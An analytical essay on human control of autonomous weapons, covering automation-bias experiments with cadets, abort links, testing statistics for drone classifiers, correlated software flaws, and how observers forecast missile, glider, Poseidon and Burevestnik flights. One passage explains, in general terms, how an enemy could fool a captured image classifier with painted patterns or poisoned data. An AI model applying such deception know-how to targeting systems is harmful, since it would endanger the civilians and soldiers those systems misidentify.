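In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured how often future officers follow a machine's bad advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds for each of ten rounds, with parts of the aircraft hidden.

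In most rounds, the cadets then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. A note told them whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in training. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. These members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

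In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was correct. In a statistical model, the chance of following the AI when it was wrong was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public to the adviser's quality. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it had not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is sensible if the description of the adviser is accurate, but the Patriot crews had also heard that their system was reliable.

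The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, 44.4% of the time for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures may be too high. Kahn and colleagues say that they counted only advice that contradicted the first answer, but their 516 cadet trials are almost exactly the number of easier rounds that should have included any AI advice:

236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524

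So the 44.4% probably includes many cadets who had agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to change.

The experiment did not test whether a supervisor on the loop would fail to stop a weapon because no alarm sounded, which is the error that matters most for an abort. The cadets could change an answer only in rounds where they had received a recommendation. They were also alert, knew that mistakes were likely and had only ten rounds to complete. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. If so, improving a weapon's software may make its supervisor worse at catching the remaining mistakes.

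Distrust of automation can also cause deaths. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. CNAS blames commanders overloaded by several simultaneous threats and suggests that better automation might have prevented the shootdown. Giving an operator the final decision helps only when the operator's judgment is better than the machine's.

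### When a link makes a weapon safer

The strongest argument for a communications link is that circumstances can change while the weapon is in flight. Civilians may gather near the target, or the two sides may agree to a ceasefire. The law of war also requires attackers to cancel some attacks when circumstances change, which they can't do after launch without a way to reach the weapon.

The value of a link therefore grows with flight time. Suppose there is a 5% chance each hour that something will happen to make an attack wrong. For a 20-minute flight and an eight-hour flight, the chances are:

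1 − 0.95^(1/3) ≈ 1.7%

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

A propeller-driven drone flying at 180 km/h needs more than eight hours to cover 1,500 km. If its operators can stop it 45% of the time, as in the first example, the link prevents a wrongful strike in about 15% of launches, compared with about 0.8% on the 20-minute flight.

A link is more useful when a ceasefire is declared than when civilians appear without warning, because headquarters will tell the operators about a ceasefire and they don't have to notice anything on a screen. If the chance of noticing rises from 70% to 100% and the other figures stay the same, the chance of stopping the weapon rises from 45% to 65%.

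The link becomes a weakness when the enemy can exploit it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an enemy will use the link to divert the weapon or find its operators, and that either would do as much harm as one wrongful strike. Then the link is worth having on the eight-hour flight but not on the 20-minute one. A short flight against a fixed military target is probably safer without a link, especially if careful checks before launch have already ruled out most mistakes.

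Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that people control autonomous weapons by designing them, giving them missions and deciding when and where to use them. He thinks the Pentagon should not fixate on what an operator can do after activating one. He would certify the people who plan attacks, restrict which targets the weapons can attack and in what situations, and hold commanders accountable when something goes wrong.

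He is right that most decisions come before launch, and a commander who relies on an abort may make them carelessly. Suppose that careful checks leave a 2% chance of attacking a wrong target and hasty ones leave 4%. If a link lets operators stop 45% of the mistakes, haste with a link still leaves:

4% × (1 − 0.45) = 2.2%

That is slightly worse than careful checks with no link at all. But careful checks combined with the link would leave only 1.1%. Even careful staff cannot check for a ceasefire that has not yet been agreed. Deveraux's argument is strongest for weapons that strike within minutes and weakest for those that fly or wait for hours.

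## Can a weapon that chooses its own targets be predictable?

Deveraux wants people to control an autonomous weapon through the decisions they make before launching it, which requires them to foresee what it will do. If they can, some would say the weapon is morally and legally no different from a ballistic missile, which nobody can recall after launch either.

### The comparison with a ballistic missile

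The comparison assumes that a missile crew can foresee the results of a launch, that the users of an autonomous weapon could foresee its effects equally well, and that no other difference between the two weapons matters.

The comparison assumes that missiles are predictable, which is roughly true when the target can't move. A crew that aims at a bunker knows which bunker the warhead will reach and when, though not who will be driving past. But predictability doesn't make an attack acceptable, since the law of war forbids aiming a missile at a city even though the result is entirely predictable. At most, the comparison shows that selecting its own targets doesn't make a weapon worse.

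Users may be able to foresee the rule a weapon follows but not its victims. The people who lay a landmine know exactly what sets it off, but not whether a soldier or a child will step on it. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016) makes a similar point about two weapons that home in on radar signals. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so its operator must fire it at a known or likely radar and can consider whether that radar stands in a town. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so its operator can only judge whether attacking radars somewhere in that area is worth the likely harm to civilians.

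Responsibility is also harder to assign. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, note that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for harm from a fault that nobody could specifically anticipate. But people know that all autonomous systems sometimes fail, so those who launch one can anticipate some kind of harm. A missile crew cannot claim that hitting its target was unforeseeable, because someone chose that target.

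The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus examined three common objections to autonomous weapons: that nobody would be responsible for what they do, that they violate human dignity, and that they replace human agency with artificial agency. He found that some of these objections do not distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones, but he still considered autonomous weapons problematic at present because they are not predictable enough. The comparison with the missile therefore depends mainly on whether designers can make autonomous weapons predictable enough.

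In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to the diplomats discussing these weapons in Geneva, Wallach (2016) said that nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable. A weapon is predictable only to a degree, which could in theory be expressed as a probability. He thought complex adaptive systems would occasionally surprise their users, and he urged a broad prohibition with perhaps a few exceptions. But weapons that select their own targets vary greatly in complexity.

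### Fixed rules and learned recognition

The Harpy detects radar transmissions and dives on their source. A weapon of this type compares the signals it receives with stored characteristics of enemy radars, such as frequency and pulse interval. Anyone who knows these characteristics can work out in advance whether it would attack a given radar. Before a launch, staff can check which airport, ship and friendly radars in the area match.

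A drone that recognises targets by camera usually relies on a neural network, a program whose designers do not write the rule for telling a tank from a lorry. They show it many labelled pictures and adjust millions of internal numbers until its answers match the labels. When the network sees a new picture, it gives each category a score, and a common last step turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If a network knows only tanks, lorries and buses, and scores them 8, 2 and 1, the formula gives:

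tank = e⁸ ÷ (e⁸ + e² + e¹) ≈ 2,981 ÷ 2,991 ≈ 99.7%

The picture could show a tractor. The network has no category for tractors, so 99.7% means only that "tank" fits much better than "lorry" or "bus". Scharre describes an experiment with networks that generally identified objects as well as people did. The networks were over 99.6% confident that patterns resembling static or wavy lines were animals or other objects. Recognition software has improved a great deal since that work appeared in 2015, but *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) still describes AI systems as brittle. It contrasts machines that fail in repeatable ways with AI that does extremely well on familiar data and then falters in new settings.

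| | Harpy | Drone with a trained image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an attack | A signal that fits a stored description | A picture that scores highly enough as a target |
| How users can check it beforehand | Compare known radars with the description | Try it on many pictures |
| Typical mistake | Attacks a friendly or civilian radar that fits | Attacks an object that resembles the training pictures in a way people may not notice |
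| How an enemy might fool it | Switch off the radar, or set up a decoy transmitter | Disguise vehicles, or find a pattern that changes the score |

Hand-written rules are predictable only while they are short. Scharre cites estimates that software typically contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, and that rigorous testing has sometimes reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter runs on more than 20 million lines. At the lowest of those rates, it would contain:

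20,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × 0.1 = 2,000 errors

A trained network whose weights stay fixed after testing at least gives the same answer to the same picture every time. A weapon that keeps learning in the field can change its answer, and Miller considers such weapons less predictable, other things being equal.

### Unfamiliar conditions, deception and opaque reasoning

A classifier's mistakes often come from its data. Spazian and colleagues list the most common problems as incomplete, low-quality or false data, and differences between the data used in development and the data encountered in use. A network trained on clean vehicles in summer may do badly with muddy ones under camouflage nets. In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) argues that such failures are certain to happen but impossible to anticipate individually.

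This would matter less if testers could measure how often a classifier makes mistakes. Commanders could then plan for those mistakes as they do for dud shells, which occur at a known rate.

Enemies have reason to make a weapon behave differently in combat than it did in testing. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that adversaries will corrupt training data, craft misleading inputs and manipulate a weapon's behaviour, turning their opponent's reliance on autonomy into a weakness. Owners of the radar-seeking Harpy can foresee the obvious countermeasures, which are to switch off the radar or set up a decoy transmitter. But if an enemy recovers a working image classifier from a crashed drone, its engineers can test altered pictures on a computer until they find a pattern that makes a tank look like a bus, then paint that pattern on all their tanks. An error that affected one picture in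 10,000 during testing might now affect nearly every picture of those tanks, and the drone's owners wouldn't know which pattern caused it.

They may not be able to find out by examining the network either, because its millions of numbers do not form reasons that a person can read. If most of the training pictures of enemy tanks showed muddy ground, the network might have learned to look for mud. It would pass every test in which tanks stood in mud, but could then attack a muddy farmyard.

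Opaque recognition software is less dangerous when it only advises an analyst, who can look at the picture if a suggestion seems odd. But *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that giving the same kind of software authority to attack could lead to mistaken engagements that nobody could have foreseen. Miller accepts that AI weapons with a person in the loop might also be unpredictable, but thinks the problem is likely to be worse without one.

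### Technical and operational predictability

A weapon can work exactly as it did in testing and still surprise the people who launched it. Holland Michel therefore distinguishes technical predictability, which is whether a system performs in use as it did in testing, from operational predictability, which is whether its users can anticipate what it will do on a particular mission. If six radars in an area match a Harpy's target description and each is equally likely to switch on first, a guess about which one it will hit has a one-in-six chance of being right, even if the Harpy never malfunctions.

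A drone with a poor classifier can still be predictable if it operates in a simple place. If it is released over a stretch of sea that contains one enemy ship, it will hit that ship or nothing, so its users can foresee the possible results quite well.

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea of predictability to correct results as well as mistakes. A drone may destroy an enemy command vehicle that nobody knew was there. The attack succeeds, but if the vehicle was parked beside a clinic, the commander never had the chance to weigh the risk to the patients.

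*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) treats unpredictability as a general risk of these weapons. Scharre considered it a common misunderstanding to call complex autonomous systems unpredictable, because they may behave predictably and safely in most conditions. He argued that nobody can confidently verify their behaviour in all conditions, so users don't know exactly which conditions are safe. His view is more useful to a commander, who needs to know whether a weapon will behave predictably at a particular place and time.

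Testers can measure technical predictability on a range. Operational predictability depends on what is in the target area, so mission planners have to judge it each time. Spazian and colleagues conclude that predictability is neither fixed nor universally measurable, so a laboratory probably could not certify a weapon as predictable once and for all.

### How many tests would be enough?

Say that a weapon attacks the wrong thing in a fraction p of its missions, and that each test is a separate, realistic mission. The chance of n tests in a row without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly ask how large p could be before such a clean record had only a 5% chance of happening:

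(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p when p is small. After 30 clean tests, a failure rate of 10% is still plausible. After 300, the upper limit is about 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need:

n ≈ 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 clean tests

A single failure raises the number of tests required to about 4,700. The true failure rate may be far below the limit, even zero, but the tests can't show this.

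If autonomous drones attacked the wrong target once in every 1,000 missions, an army that launched 20,000 of them a day, the rate at which Russia planned to make FPV drones, would attack about 20 wrong targets a day.

Three thousand tests are affordable for a cheap drone, but firing 3,000 Tomahawks at $3.64 million each would cost about $10.9 billion. Testers can save money by flying the sensors and software on an aircraft without firing anything. They would still have to repeat the tests often because, as Wallach pointed out, each corrected error or added feature can change how the software behaves. An army that updated its drones every month would need about 100 test flights a day to repeat all 3,000 tests.

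### Why battlefields break the calculation

The 3/n rule assumes that tests are independent draws from an unchanging process. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists this assumption among eight behind military testing that AI agents call into question. The paper is about command systems, but the assumption is also doubtful for a weapon with a trained classifier, even if the classifier doesn't learn in the field.

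Tests are often less independent than they look. A team might fly 3,000 missions over only 30 different places, and the classifier's mistakes might depend mostly on the place. The team would then have something closer to 30 tests than to 3,000, and the limit on the failure rate would be:

3 ÷ 30 = 10%

The process also changes when the weapon leaves the test range. Imagine that 95% of battlefield missions resemble the tests and have a failure rate of 0.1%, while the other 5% involve unfamiliar conditions in which the weapon fails 20% of the time. The overall rate is:

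0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%

That figure is 11 times what the tests suggested, and nearly all of it comes from conditions the tests didn't cover. A more accurate classifier would barely reduce it unless it also did better in those conditions. Keeping the weapon out of them would remove most of the risk, but someone would have to recognise them beforehand. The enemy will also try to raise the share of unfamiliar conditions above 5%.

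A simulation can run a million missions overnight, but only under the conditions its programmers thought to include. Scharre quotes a 2015 US Air Force report that found "too many possible states and combination of states" in autonomous software for anyone to test each one.

### The damage done before people regain control

Testing can't rule out mistakes, so Scharre asks how much harm a weapon could do before people correct it, which he calls its damage potential. This depends on the warhead and the surroundings, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people need to notice the fault and act. Operational risk combines damage potential with the probability of failure.

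He illustrates it with four weapons that could share the same radar seeker. The two drones were hypothetical.

| Weapon | What the operator approves | If the seeker mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | An attack on a known or likely radar | It may hit one wrong radar, if one is in view during its short flight. The operator can stop firing more |
| Harpy | A search over a wide area | Each Harpy may hit one wrong radar. Those already flying may be impossible to recall |
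| Drone that asks before each shot | Each radar it finds | One missile may go astray. The operator can refuse the next request |
| Drone that fires without asking | A whole patrol | It may go on attacking until it runs out of missiles |

A drone that carries eight missiles and wrongly attacks a new target every ten minutes would make six such attacks if its owners took an hour to regain control, and eight if they never did. If it needed approval for each shot, an alert operator might stop it after one. The probability of an error could be the same in all three cases.

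People can take much longer than an hour to understand a fault. In 1979 the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partially melted down after a minor leak led to a series of failures. Several automatic safety systems and the reactor's operators responded within 13 seconds. But the operators did not discover that a pressure valve was stuck open until two hours and 20 minutes into the accident, partly because its indicator light had also failed. Scharre concludes from this case and from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" that complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly will eventually fail in ways that nobody predicted.

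Requiring a person to approve each shot offers less protection than Scharre's comparison implies when the operator sees only the faulty seeker's data. A person approved the Patriot shot that destroyed the British Tornado. Still, Patriot units made two such mistakes in 2003 rather than dozens, and people could halt the system after the first. Scharre acknowledges that an operator will often prevent only the second mistake.

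### A thousand weapons with the same flaw

An army's weapons can fail one at a time or all together, even if the average number of failures is the same. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target on any given day. If the failures are independent, the army should expect about one a day, and the chance of ten or more in a day is roughly one in ten million.

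Now suppose all 1,000 drones run the same software, which has a flaw that appears only in certain conditions, such as a particular kind of haze. If those conditions occur across the front on one day in 1,000, the average is still one wrong attack a day. But the army would typically see no wrong attacks for months or years, then 1,000 in one day.

Before that day, the drones with the shared flaw would have the better record. Testing would probably miss the flaw too. If testers flew their 3,000 missions within 30 days, the chance that the haze appeared during that time would be:

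1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%

Shared flaws have already appeared in military software. Scharre reports that eight American F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, and that the air force nearly lost all of them. Testing had not revealed what the software would do at the date line, even though the line itself was well known.

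Scharre thinks that human variety protects armies against failures of this kind, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. That is true when soldiers observe the world for themselves, but soldiers who share a doctrine or read the same display can repeat an error. The Patriot crews, for example, had learned to trust the same system.

An army could imitate human variety by dividing its 1,000 drones equally among four differently designed classifiers, so that a flaw in only one classifier would affect at most 250 drones. But each classifier would need its own 3,000 clean tests, or 12,000 in all, and the four might still share a flaw if the designers trained them on the same pictures. Limiting how many drones are active at once would require less testing, and would limit how many can fail before anyone notices.

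### Can limits replace control?

Commanders can also limit what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. Besides shrinking the area that a drone can reach, a time limit or a quieter search area reduces the number of things it can mistake for a target. If a classifier wrongly identifies one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a tank, the chance of at least one such error on a mission depends on how many vehicles it examines:

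500 vehicles: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

20 vehicles: 1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

A commander who sends the drone to a quiet valley for 15 minutes makes it about 20 times less likely to make a mistake, even though the classifier is equally good in both cases.

Limits on time and area also have the advantage of not relying on the classifier. A timer will end the mission even if the drone classifies every tractor as a tank, and a boundary will still work if the drone can determine its position. A limit on target type is weaker if the classifier enforces it, because a drone restricted to tanks will still attack a tractor that it has misclassified as one. The limit is stronger when the sensor enforces it. The Harpy, for example, can't misidentify a tractor as a radar, because a tractor doesn't transmit radar signals.

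*Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that people find some older automatic defences easier to control because they stay in a known place, their users are beside them and can switch them off, and they attack simple targets such as incoming shells or missiles. These are good reasons to prefer such systems to roaming ones. But the Patriot batteries of 2003 broadly fitted this description, and their criteria for recognising a missile were still loose enough to include a friendly Tornado jet. A simple target profile helps only if friendly aircraft and civilian objects don't fit it.

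Scharre wrote in 2016 that armies could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully against military vehicles or under the sea, where there were no civilians and the weapons' operation was sufficiently restricted in time and space. Spazian and colleagues similarly thought that constrained autonomy could be feasible and lawful for certain tasks under certain conditions, but that systems performing every step of a mission by themselves probably were not.

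Limits set before launch cannot adjust to what happens afterwards, which matters more the longer a weapon flies. The Harpy can search for two and a half hours, so in practice it is less predictable than a missile aimed at a bunker, despite its short rule and simple sensor.

Armies fighting in Ukraine have little reason to publish the error rates of their autonomous drones and, for drones without a data link, may not know them. The people a drone hits cannot tell whether the software made an error or worked as intended. An army could get better figures by flying drones over the front without firing, using software that records what it would have attacked, and then having people check the recordings. This would test the software against a real enemy in real mud and smoke, although the enemy would have less reason to try to fool drones that posed no danger.

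## What can the other side predict about a weapon in flight?

Governments within range of a weapon, like the people who launch it, need to foresee what it will do. They often have only minutes to decide whether it is coming for them and whether it carries a nuclear warhead. Radar operators can usually work out where a ballistic missile is going well before it lands, but they can't see what is inside the warhead. If the missile can turn, they may not be able to predict its destination either.

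### How radar operators forecast where a missile will land

A ballistic missile coasts once its engines stop, so its position and velocity at any moment determine where it will come down. A radar measures the missile's direction and uses the time an echo takes to return to calculate its distance. Two such measurements a known time apart give the velocity.

Small errors in speed grow into large errors on the ground. A missile that reaches 7 km a second above the atmosphere, climbing at 23 degrees, lands about 9,300 km away, and each extra metre per second carries it about 5.7 km further. In *Adaptive Temporal Decorrelation of State Estimates* (2024), a paper on tracking software, a simulated radar with a beam one-thousandth of a radian wide follows a missile through a 700-second flight. At a distance of 1,000 km such a beam is 1 km across, so a single echo might misplace the missile by about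 500 m to one side. If the missile is crossing the beam and the radar takes two fixes ten seconds apart:

speed error ≈ √2 × 500 m ÷ 10 s ≈ 70 metres per second

forecast error ≈ 70 × 5.7 km ≈ 400 km

With 100 seconds between the fixes, the speed error falls to 7 metres per second and the forecast error to 40 km. The first forecast might show which country the missile will hit, and the second could tell a missile field from a city. Real radars do better because they combine many fixes. Software can also infer things the radar doesn't measure. *Joint Smoothing, Tracking, and Forecasting Based on Continuous-Time Target Trajectory Fitting* (2017) gives the example of a falling object for which only altitude is measured. Fitting a curve to the altitudes gives the object's speed and how strongly the air slows it, which helps defenders tell a heavy warhead from a light decoy during re-entry.

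On 28 October 2026 a Russian submarine in the Sea of Okhotsk fired a Bulava ballistic missile at a test range in the Arctic, more than 600 km from Norway and Finland, according to Infobae's *Rusia probó el lanzamiento de un misil Bulavá desde un submarino nuclear* (2026). Even a forecast of the landing point with an error of 400 km would have indicated that neither country was the target.

Forecasts also help a government judge what kind of attack it faces. Three hundred tracks ending at its missile silos look like an attempt to disarm it, while one track ending in a neighbouring country does not. Petrov used the number of missiles in this way in 1983, although he had only a satellite report. But many missiles carry several warheads, and the last stage aims each one separately, so the forecast can change until that stage has released them all.

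A fixed path makes a weapon's flight predictable to the adversary as well as the operator. In *U.S. Conventional Prompt Global Strike* (2008), a National Research Council committee thought observers could be highly confident of a ballistic missile's target. It also noted that hundreds of test and space launches had given warning crews practice in recognising harmless flights.

### Missiles that can turn

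A hypersonic weapon's position and velocity don't determine where it will land, because it can use the air to turn. These weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and lower than ICBMs. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023) describes the two main types. A hypersonic glide vehicle separates from a rocket and glides without power along the outer atmosphere, while a hypersonic cruise missile has an air-breathing engine. Russia has put a nuclear glider, the Avangard, on some of its ICBMs. China has tested the DF-17, a shorter-range missile whose glider can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead.

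Flying low also hides gliders from a ground radar, because the earth's curve blocks its line of sight. It can detect an object 1,000 km up from about 3,400 km away, but an object 40 km up only from within about 700 km. A glider travelling at 3 km a second covers 700 km in about four minutes.

Acton (2013), in *Silver Bullet*, separates three things that an observing government may be unable to tell.

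| Ambiguity | What the observer can't tell | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Which country the weapon will hit | A government prepares to retaliate for an attack on its neighbour |
| Warhead | Whether it is nuclear or conventional | A government treats a conventional strike as the start of a nuclear war |
| Target | Which forces the attacker wants to destroy | A government thinks a strike on its conventional forces is aimed at its nuclear ones |

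Suppose that one country fires a conventional glider at an air base in Country A. Country B, a nuclear power, has missile silos 500 km to one side of that base. The glider flies at 3 km a second and can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, about the strength of gravity. If turning did not slow it down, its tightest turn would have a radius of:

3,000² ÷ 10 = 900,000 m = 900 km

It could therefore fly straight towards the base in Country A and still reach Country B's silos if it turned no later than:

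√(900² − 400²) ≈ 806 km

before the base. At that point it is about four and a half minutes from the base. Until then, Country B can't rule out that its silos are the target.

Country B's ground radar detects the glider too late to help. If the radar stands beside the silos and the glider stays on course, the radar will first detect it about 500 km from the base, when the glider can no longer reach the silos. If the glider turns towards the silos, Country B gets about four minutes' warning. Before the radar detects the glider, the only evidence of the launch may be a satellite's report of the rocket's heat. The National Research Council thought this was the dangerous situation, because a government that detects a launch but can't predict the missile's path might overreact, whereas one that detects no launch or can track the missile well won't.

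Acton wrote in 2013 that observers could not track a glider after its rocket burned out. The United States has since launched satellites meant to follow gliders by their heat. Better tracking would give Country B more time to see a turn, but it could not rule out a future turn.

Country B's alarm should depend on how many gliders there are and how many missiles it has. If it has 100 silos and detects ten launches, then assuming each missile launched carries one glider, it loses at most ten silos by waiting. If it has only ten silos, it could lose them all and may be tempted to launch on warning.

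### Conventional Trident

A ballistic missile's path leaves little doubt about where it will land, but it doesn't show what the missile carries. That uncertainty became the main objection to an American plan in 2006. The Pentagon asked Congress for $127 million to begin replacing the nuclear warheads on 24 Trident submarine missiles with metal slugs or bundles of rods, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. Each of 12 submarines would carry two converted missiles alongside 22 nuclear ones. The aim was to hit urgent targets, such as terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, anywhere in the world within an hour.

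President Putin said in his annual address that the launch of a conventionally armed ballistic missile could provoke a full-scale nuclear counterattack. His chief of staff complained that there was "nothing written on it" to show what warhead it carried. The Arms Control Association's *Off Target* explained that the United States could have put conventional land-based missiles at a separate base, where Russian satellites might distinguish their launches from nuclear ones. Satellites could not use location to distinguish launches from a submarine that carried both types. *Sub Based Conventional Ballistic Missiles Could Trigger Nuclear Escalation* (Hess, 2006) quoted Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and former Navy adviser, who warned of an accidental nuclear exchange with Russia.

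General James Cartwright, who led US Strategic Command and promoted the plan, replied that armed forces had long managed the same problem with bombers, artillery and cruise missiles, which could carry nuclear or conventional warheads. The National Research Council's committee largely agreed. It accepted that Russia or China would almost have to assume that a Trident flying towards it from an unusual part of the ocean was nuclear. But it concluded that critics had overstated the ambiguity, because a government that saw only one missile would have every reason to doubt that the United States was starting a nuclear war, and to hold its fire.

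Its argument is convincing in peacetime, but weaker during a war between nuclear powers. One nuclear warhead could disable radars or communications before a larger attack, and the committee acknowledged that other governments might suspect such a precursor strike. Radar could show that only one missile was coming and roughly where it would land, but not whether more would follow.

*Make Trident Conventional*, by a writer for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes taking the nuclear warheads off every Trident and inviting Russian and Chinese inspectors to check. That would remove the ambiguity as long as the inspections continued, but it would also remove the U.S. nuclear weapons best protected from a first strike. The committee pointed out that an American promise not to put nuclear warheads on a conventional missile would not be enough, because other governments could not be sure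 it had been kept.

Congress rejected most of the 2007 request and the next year put $100 million into research on a wider range of fast conventional weapons instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Warheads for Long-Range Ballistic Missiles*. The United States then gave priority to gliders, whose flatter paths would look different from those of nuclear ballistic missiles, the Carnegie Moscow Center (2013) reported. This reduced ambiguity about the warhead but made the weapon's destination harder to predict. Acton thought that the unpredictable destinations would make every risk of escalation worse, and that warhead ambiguity had never been the most serious risk. Observers can also no longer assume that a glider is conventional, because Russia has nuclear gliders and China has gliders that can carry either type of warhead.

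Nobody ever fired a conventional Trident at an enemy, so the debate shows what officials feared, not how Russia would have reacted. The closest real case came in November 2024, when Russia fired an Oreshnik, a ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile carried non-nuclear warheads, and Russia had notified the United States shortly beforehand. No nuclear power responded with nuclear weapons, which gives some support to the committee's view. But Russia fired only one missile, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the strike did not test how a government would react if it thought its own nuclear forces were the target.

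### Poseidon and Burevestnik

Russia is developing two nuclear-powered weapons whose routes nobody outside Russia could forecast. Poseidon is a torpedo about 24 metres long that would cross an ocean and attack a coast with a nuclear warhead. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, gives its reported range as 10,000 km and its maximum depth as 1,000 metres. Estimates of its top speed run to 70 knots, or about 130 km/h. At that speed, its longest journey would last:

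10,000 ÷ 130 ≈ 77 hours

Il Giornale's *Khabarovsk, il sottomarino russo che può lanciare i Poseidon* cites the naval analyst H. I. Sutton's warning that much of the information about the Poseidon is exaggerated or speculative. Estimates of its warhead's yield range from 2 to 100 megatons.

Burevestnik is a cruise missile that heats air with a reactor instead of burning fuel. Russia's top general said it flew 14,000 km in about 15 hours in an October 2025 test, an average of about 930 km/h. It flies 50 to 100 metres above the surface, according to 72news.ru's *Washington Examiner указал США на отсутствие аналогов ракете «Буревестник»*. A radar at ground level would detect it at 50 metres from only about 25 km away, less than 100 seconds before it arrived. Radar aircraft could detect it sooner if they were in the right place, but a missile with that range can approach from any direction.

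Neither weapon seems to be in service yet. *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes Putin as saying in May 2026 that work on both was in its "final stage". The submarine Khabarovsk, which can reportedly carry six Poseidons, began sea trials on 17 August. Until it enters service, the Belgorod is the only submarine that can launch them. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reports that in late August Russia moved both of its missile-tracking aircraft to the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, which analysts took as a sign of another Burevestnik test.

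Burevestnik's record gives reason to doubt the official account. *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile* reports that by 2019 American intelligence and Western analysts had counted at least 13 tests and considered two of them partly successful. An explosion during a test that year killed seven people. Russia never identified the weapon, but the United States said it was Burevestnik, according to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*. The United States and the Soviet Union both worked on nuclear-powered missiles during the Cold War and gave them up as too dangerous.

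It is also unclear whether commanders could communicate with either weapon after launch. Ordinary radio waves barely penetrate seawater. The very low frequencies that navies use to reach submarines penetrate about 20 metres, and the lowest frequencies, which carry only a few characters at a time, penetrate a few hundred. A Poseidon cruising at 1,000 metres could not receive an abort order unless it rose to a shallower depth. Burevestnik flies through the air, so it could receive a satellite signal. Tracking aircraft collect data from it during tests, but that does not show that an armed missile would accept commands.

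If a war ended on the second day of a Poseidon torpedo's voyage, Russia might have no way to stop the torpedo from destroying a port on the fourth. The target country might not know that it was coming. If Russia knew and warned the target country, that country could do little except evacuate its coast or try to find the torpedo.

### Can weapons that turn make deterrence more secure?

The case for such weapons starts with missile defence. An interceptor has to fly to a point where it will meet the warhead, so its crew needs to forecast the warhead's path. The predictability that reassures a government about where a missile is going also helps it shoot the missile down. Suppose that an interceptor needs 100 seconds to reach the meeting point, and that a glider starts to accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared just after the interceptor leaves. By the end, the glider will be away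 from that point by:

½ × 10 × 100² = 50,000 m = 50 km

A ballistic warhead would be almost exactly where the crew expected.

This affects second-strike capability. In the earlier example, ten of a state's 100 missiles survived a surprise attack. If defences stopped 90% of them, one would get through on average, and an attacker might accept that risk. If the ten carried gliders and defences stopped only 20%, eight would get through. A government that knows this has less reason to launch on warning or to fear a rival's missile shield.

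Russia makes this argument. According to TASS, it began developing Burevestnik after the United States decided in December 2001 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences, and its defence ministry says the new weapons are meant to prevent aggression. Analysts at the US Naval Institute describe Poseidon similarly, as an alternative means of retaliation that Western defences are less able to stop. In *Golden Dome and Strategic Stability*, a discussion at the Washington think tank CSIS, one speaker instead called Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, stabilising and blamed Russian and Chinese weapons programmes for the instability.

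Russia's need for such weapons is doubtful. The United States has had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to use against ICBMs. If it fired two at each warhead and every pair succeeded, it would stop 22 warheads. Russia has hundreds of warheads on submarines and mobile launchers. A much larger American missile defense could change that, and China had a stronger case for such weapons in 2006, when only about two dozen of its ICBMs could reach the United States. Even so, a state could also overwhelm missile defenses by building more ordinary missiles or adding decoys, and the destinations of its missiles would be easier to predict.

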